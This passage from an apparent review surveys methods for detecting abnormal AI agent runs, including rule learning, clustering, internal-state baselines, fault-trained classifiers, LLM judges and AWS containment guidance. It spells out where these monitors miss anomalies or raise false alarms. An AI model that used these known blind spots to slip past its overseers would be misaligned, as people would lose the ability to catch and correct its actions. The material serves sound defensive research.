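*TraceAegis* learns explicit rules from normal tool calls. It arranges the tools in levels by the order in which the agent uses them, then splits each recorded run into short units that follow those levels. For an agent that directs patients to hospital departments, one unit might be "list symptoms, recommend a department, fetch the orthopedics checklist". A language model then summarizes the conditions under which each unit occurs, for example that knee or arm pain leads to orthopedics. For each new run, the system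 checks whether its units have occurred before, and a language model checks whether their conditions hold.

The tests used this hospital agent and another that submits purchase requests for a car manufacturer, with 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal runs for each. Half of the abnormal runs contained an unfamiliar sequence of calls. The other half followed a familiar sequence but had the wrong content, such as sending a patient with back pain to psychiatry.

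With DeepSeek-V3 as the language model, the system caught 96% of abnormal runs at the hospital and 93% at the manufacturer. The reported precision implies false-alarm rates of about 3% and 7%, if the test sets contained equal numbers of normal and abnormal runs, as the reported accuracies suggest. With the smaller Gemma-3-27B, the false-alarm rate at the hospital was much higher, at about 36%.

For purchase requests, the system caught all 150 unfamiliar sequences with every language model. Familiar sequences with the wrong content were harder to catch, and even with the best models the system caught 130 of 150.

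A technology company also tried *TraceAegis* on an agent that looks for security vulnerabilities. The company's security testers created 140 abnormal runs, for example by making the agent write its report before checking its findings, and *TraceAegis* caught 132 of them. The results don't include a false-alarm rate on the company's ordinary runs.

All three agents follow nearly fixed workflows, so they resemble the Unix programs that Forrest and colleagues monitored. *Skynet* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests a method meant for more varied agents. The method represents each run as a graph, with links for data transfers and delegated work, and trains a network to place similar runs close together. It then groups 4,494 normal runs into 150 clusters and scores a new run by its distance from the nearest cluster. With a single cluster, it caught about a third fewer anomalies, so these agents'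 normal behavior seems to fall into many separate groups.

The network's training data includes altered copies of normal runs but no real attacks or failures. Each copy breaks one rule, for instance by assigning a step to the wrong agent or prolonging a series of retries. These copies are a version of the artificial anomalies that Steinwart and colleagues described, and they rely on a guess about what an attack or failure looks like.

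The system flagged 5 of 562 new normal runs, or 0.89%. It caught every anomaly from two benchmarks and 83% of the 497 from a third, ATBench. In the same comparison, *TraceAegis* caught 96% of the anomalies in one of the two easier benchmarks but only 35% of those in ATBench, with a false-alarm rate of 3.4%.

The normal runs came from simulated household chores, science experiments and online shopping, while the anomalies came from separately published collections. A detector that recognized where a run came from would therefore score very well on this test without detecting any abnormal behavior. These results would be excellent if the normal and abnormal runs had come from the same agents.

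The results on ATBench suggest that an unfamiliar source, rather than danger, caused some of the alarms from Zhang and colleagues' detector. ATBench also contains about 500 safe runs, which Zavrak used alongside the unsafe ones. Zavrak's best classifier by AUROC learned from labeled examples of both, yet it caught only 61% of unsafe runs and flagged 21% of safe ones. It would be surprising if a detector without labels could catch 83% while flagging under 1%. Running Zhang and colleagues' detector on ATBench's safe runs would show how many of its alarms are due to danger and how many to the unfamiliar source.

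### A reference made only of successes

*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) avoids this problem by comparing successes and failures from the same agent. It uses τ-bench, in which an agent serves simulated customers of an airline and a shop, and a program checks the final state of the database. In most failures, the agent gave up early and politely passed the customer to a human.

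Their detector reads the model's internal state, a list of 4,096 numbers, just before each action. From successful runs alone, it calculates the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each number. The score of a step with internal state h is

z = ‖(h − μ)/σ‖ / √4096,

and the score of a run is the highest score of any of its steps. In effect, the detector fits an ellipsoid with its axes parallel to the coordinates. It has to estimate only two values per coordinate, so it can work with very few runs. In an earlier set of data, the AUROC stayed above 0.8 when the researchers reduced the number of successful runs from 21 to 5.

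The main test had 660 runs, of which 64 were successful.

| Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Internal states | 0.79 |
| Number of steps | 0.72 |
| Repeated calls or text | 0.67 |
| Length of the transcript | 0.64 |
| Changes of tool never seen in successful runs | 0.62 |
| Embedding of the agent's text | 0.55 |
| Language-model judge (Mistral-24B) | 0.43 |

Counting an agent's steps comes fairly close to reading its internal states as a way to identify failed runs, much as elapsed time alone rivaled the robot monitors. But the overseer would have to know whether to flag long runs or short ones. Failed runs were usually longer than successful ones in the airline tasks but slightly shorter in the shop tasks.

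The embedding result depended heavily on which model simulated the customers. The AUROC was 0.81 with GPT-4o and 0.55 with a smaller open model, although the agent's settings were the same. The internal-state detector did about equally well in both cases. A text-based alarm may therefore perform quite differently with real customers than it did in testing.

Detection based on internal states was also robust to mistakes in the reference. When 30% of the supposedly successful runs had actually failed, the AUROC for internal states didn't fall, while the AUROC for text fell from 0.86 to 0.75. Most steps in a failed run are ordinary, so including failed runs hardly changes averages taken over steps.

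Combining internal states, text and tool errors caught 63% of failures at a 10% false-alarm rate. A quarter of the alarms would be real failures if 5% of runs fail, but only 6% would be if 1% fail. Naagarajan and Streif recommend using the score to decide which runs people should read first. On failures without any tool error, the internal-state detector's AUROC was only 0.62.

The agent in this test failed 90% of the time, so few companies would deploy it, and a better agent might fail in less obvious ways. A company that rents its model from a provider usually can't read the model's internal states. Companies with access to those states may also be able to find the step where a run went wrong. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) describes a one-class method that learns how the internal states change from step to step in successful runs and looks for departures from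 that pattern.

### Detectors that learn from faults

*TrajAD* takes the opposite approach and trains on faults. Its dataset has 63,484 trajectories from mathematics, programming, web navigation and other tasks, half of them normal and half faulty. The faulty half contains three kinds of problem in about equal numbers: the agent fails at the task, succeeds but wastes steps (for instance by going in a circle), or carries on when the task is impossible or already complete.

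A model with 4 billion parameters, trained to report whether a run is anomalous and where the first error occurs, had an F1 of 0.82, compared with 0.70 for the best model without this training. It identified the faulty step in 54% of cases, while none of the other models exceeded 10%. Its precision and recall, both about 0.82, imply that roughly one good run in six raises an alarm, which is too many for most reviewers. The other models had at most 8 billion parameters, so the comparison doesn't show how the largest models would do.

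Training on faults helps less with locating errors in a new kind of task. When the researchers trained the detector without tasks set in simulated physical environments and then tested it on them, F1 was 0.83, almost the same as with full training, but the share of correctly identified steps fell from 53% to 38%. The faults in the new tasks came from the same three categories, so this doesn't test whether the detector can recognize a kind of fault that wasn't constructed for training.

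*MAADBench* (Ma, Hofmann et al., 2026) compares 25 detectors on logs from teams of agents that solve escape-room puzzles. A program checks every step, so the labels don't depend on anyone's judgment. The detectors relied heavily on labeled anomalies, and the advantage of having labels was about 1.5 times as large as it is for ordinary tabular data.

Both the detectors' results and the agents' errors also varied with the language model behind the agents. DeepSeek-R1 failed more than half of the steps that involved picking out a clue among distractions, while four other models succeeded in at least 97% of them. But DeepSeek-R1 did better than all the others at choosing which puzzle to solve next. A company that changes its agent's model may therefore get different mistakes, even if the new model makes fewer overall.

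Depending on the model, between 8% and 30% of the failed steps occurred in puzzles that the agents still solved. An overseer who treats every successful run as normal will include these failed steps in the baseline.

### How well language models judge runs

A language model can also judge runs without a baseline. Unlike a distance measure, it can compare a run with the task and the rules. The judges tested in *Trajectory Guard* mostly did well, but judges did much worse in other tests.

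*AgentForesight* (2026) measured how often language models raise false alarms when auditing safe runs by teams of agents, and how accurately they find the decisive error in unsafe runs.

| Auditor | Safe runs flagged | Errors correctly located |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 86% | 38% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 69% | 33% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 68% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 43% | 54% |
| Model with 7 billion parameters, trained for the job | 2.4% | 60% |

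The auditors watch a run as it unfolds, so they have many chances to raise a false alarm, which may explain some of the difference. The faults in *Trajectory Guard* are also easier to spot, such as a search for new apps in the middle of a telephone-plan request.

On τ-bench, the transcript often doesn't show whether the agent succeeded. Some tasks require no change to the database, so a polite handover to a human can be the right ending or a failure. When Naagarajan and Streif asked Mistral-24B to rate runs from 0 to 100, it rated 97% of them as failures, including all 64 successes. Using the probability the model assigned to its verdict as a finer score gave an AUROC of 0.43. They cite another study in which five judges with five prompt styles never exceeded 0.65 on a related benchmark. A judge that could inspect the database might do much better, but would cost more to run.

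An overseer can calibrate a judge's score on normal runs, like any other anomaly score. This would control the false-alarm rates in the table above if the judges gave graded scores instead of a yes or no. Calibration would not help on τ-bench, where the judge's scores hardly distinguished failures from successes.

Specialized training seems to help more than size. In *OpenClawBench* (2026), a 12-billion-parameter model trained on 9,809 labeled trajectories of real agents did better than GPT-5.4, which had no such training, on the runs of every agent model tested. Like the small model in *AgentForesight*, it was trained on examples of faults, so neither result is evidence for detectors that learn only from normal behavior.

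### Baselines in deployed systems

*AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies*, guidance from Amazon Web Services for companies that run agents on its cloud, recommends collecting data on each agent for two to four weeks. The suggested measures include how often the agent uses each tool, how many rounds of reasoning it needs, how often it escalates and how many tasks it completes. Software then learns a normal range for each measure and raises an alarm when a value falls outside it. Unusual behavior goes to a human reviewer, and signs of a security problem trigger immediate escalation.

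The guidance recommends updating the bands with a rolling window, weekly for agents under active development and monthly or less often for stable ones. It warns that a baseline fixed at deployment will eventually flag every day as abnormal. It doesn't recommend also keeping the original baseline, although doing so would help an overseer notice a slow decline.

AWS's *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment* adds that each type of agent needs its own measures. A customer-support agent might need limits on how many emails it sends and how many different customers' records it opens, while a coding agent might need limits on the commands it runs. When an anomaly is severe enough, the system automatically saves a copy of the agent's memory and pending operations, revokes its credentials and sends alerts to the workflows that depend on it. More than one person should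 approve putting the agent back into operation.

Neither document gives a false-alarm rate or a detection rate, so they show what Amazon recommends but not how well it works. Research offers some support for a separate baseline for each agent. *TripletAD* (2026) tested ways to find the faulty step in the runs of two agents, one doing simulated household tasks and one answering questions about videos. Every method was less accurate on the household tasks when a single detector covered both agents. The detectors learned from labeled faults, so the result may not fully apply to a baseline of normal behavior.

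Bands on separate measures have the same weakness as separate limits on calls and dollars, and false alarms add up across measures as they do across the steps of a run. Most of these measures also summarize many runs. One fraudulent refund among 200 in a day hardly changes the average number of calls, so such bands are better for detecting that an agent has changed than for catching a single bad run.

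A company can instead write down what the agent may do. Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026), in *Agent-Native Applications*, propose including a "behavioral envelope" in an application's specification. The envelope lists the permitted connections between agents, tools and data, and the points where a human must approve an action. A separate layer of software enforces it, whatever the agent decides. Defining the envelope requires no logs, and it doesn't change when the agent's behavior drifts. But like any fixed rule, it depends on someone anticipating what to forbid.

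Published error rates from deployed systems are rare. *ADR* (2026) describes a system that monitors AI agents inside a company and sends suspicious sessions to human analysts. The analysts judged 34% of the alerts to be real problems, 17% to be real but harmless, and 49% to be false. These figures measure precision, not the false-alarm rate.

A precision of 34% is far higher than the roughly 1% calculated earlier for very rare problems, probably because the most frequent real problem, exposure of passwords and other credentials, is fairly common. Other kinds of attack were extremely rare. Most of the false alerts came from complicated but legitimate sessions, such as analyzing a large codebase. The harmless alerts came mainly from the company's own security testers using real attack techniques with permission.
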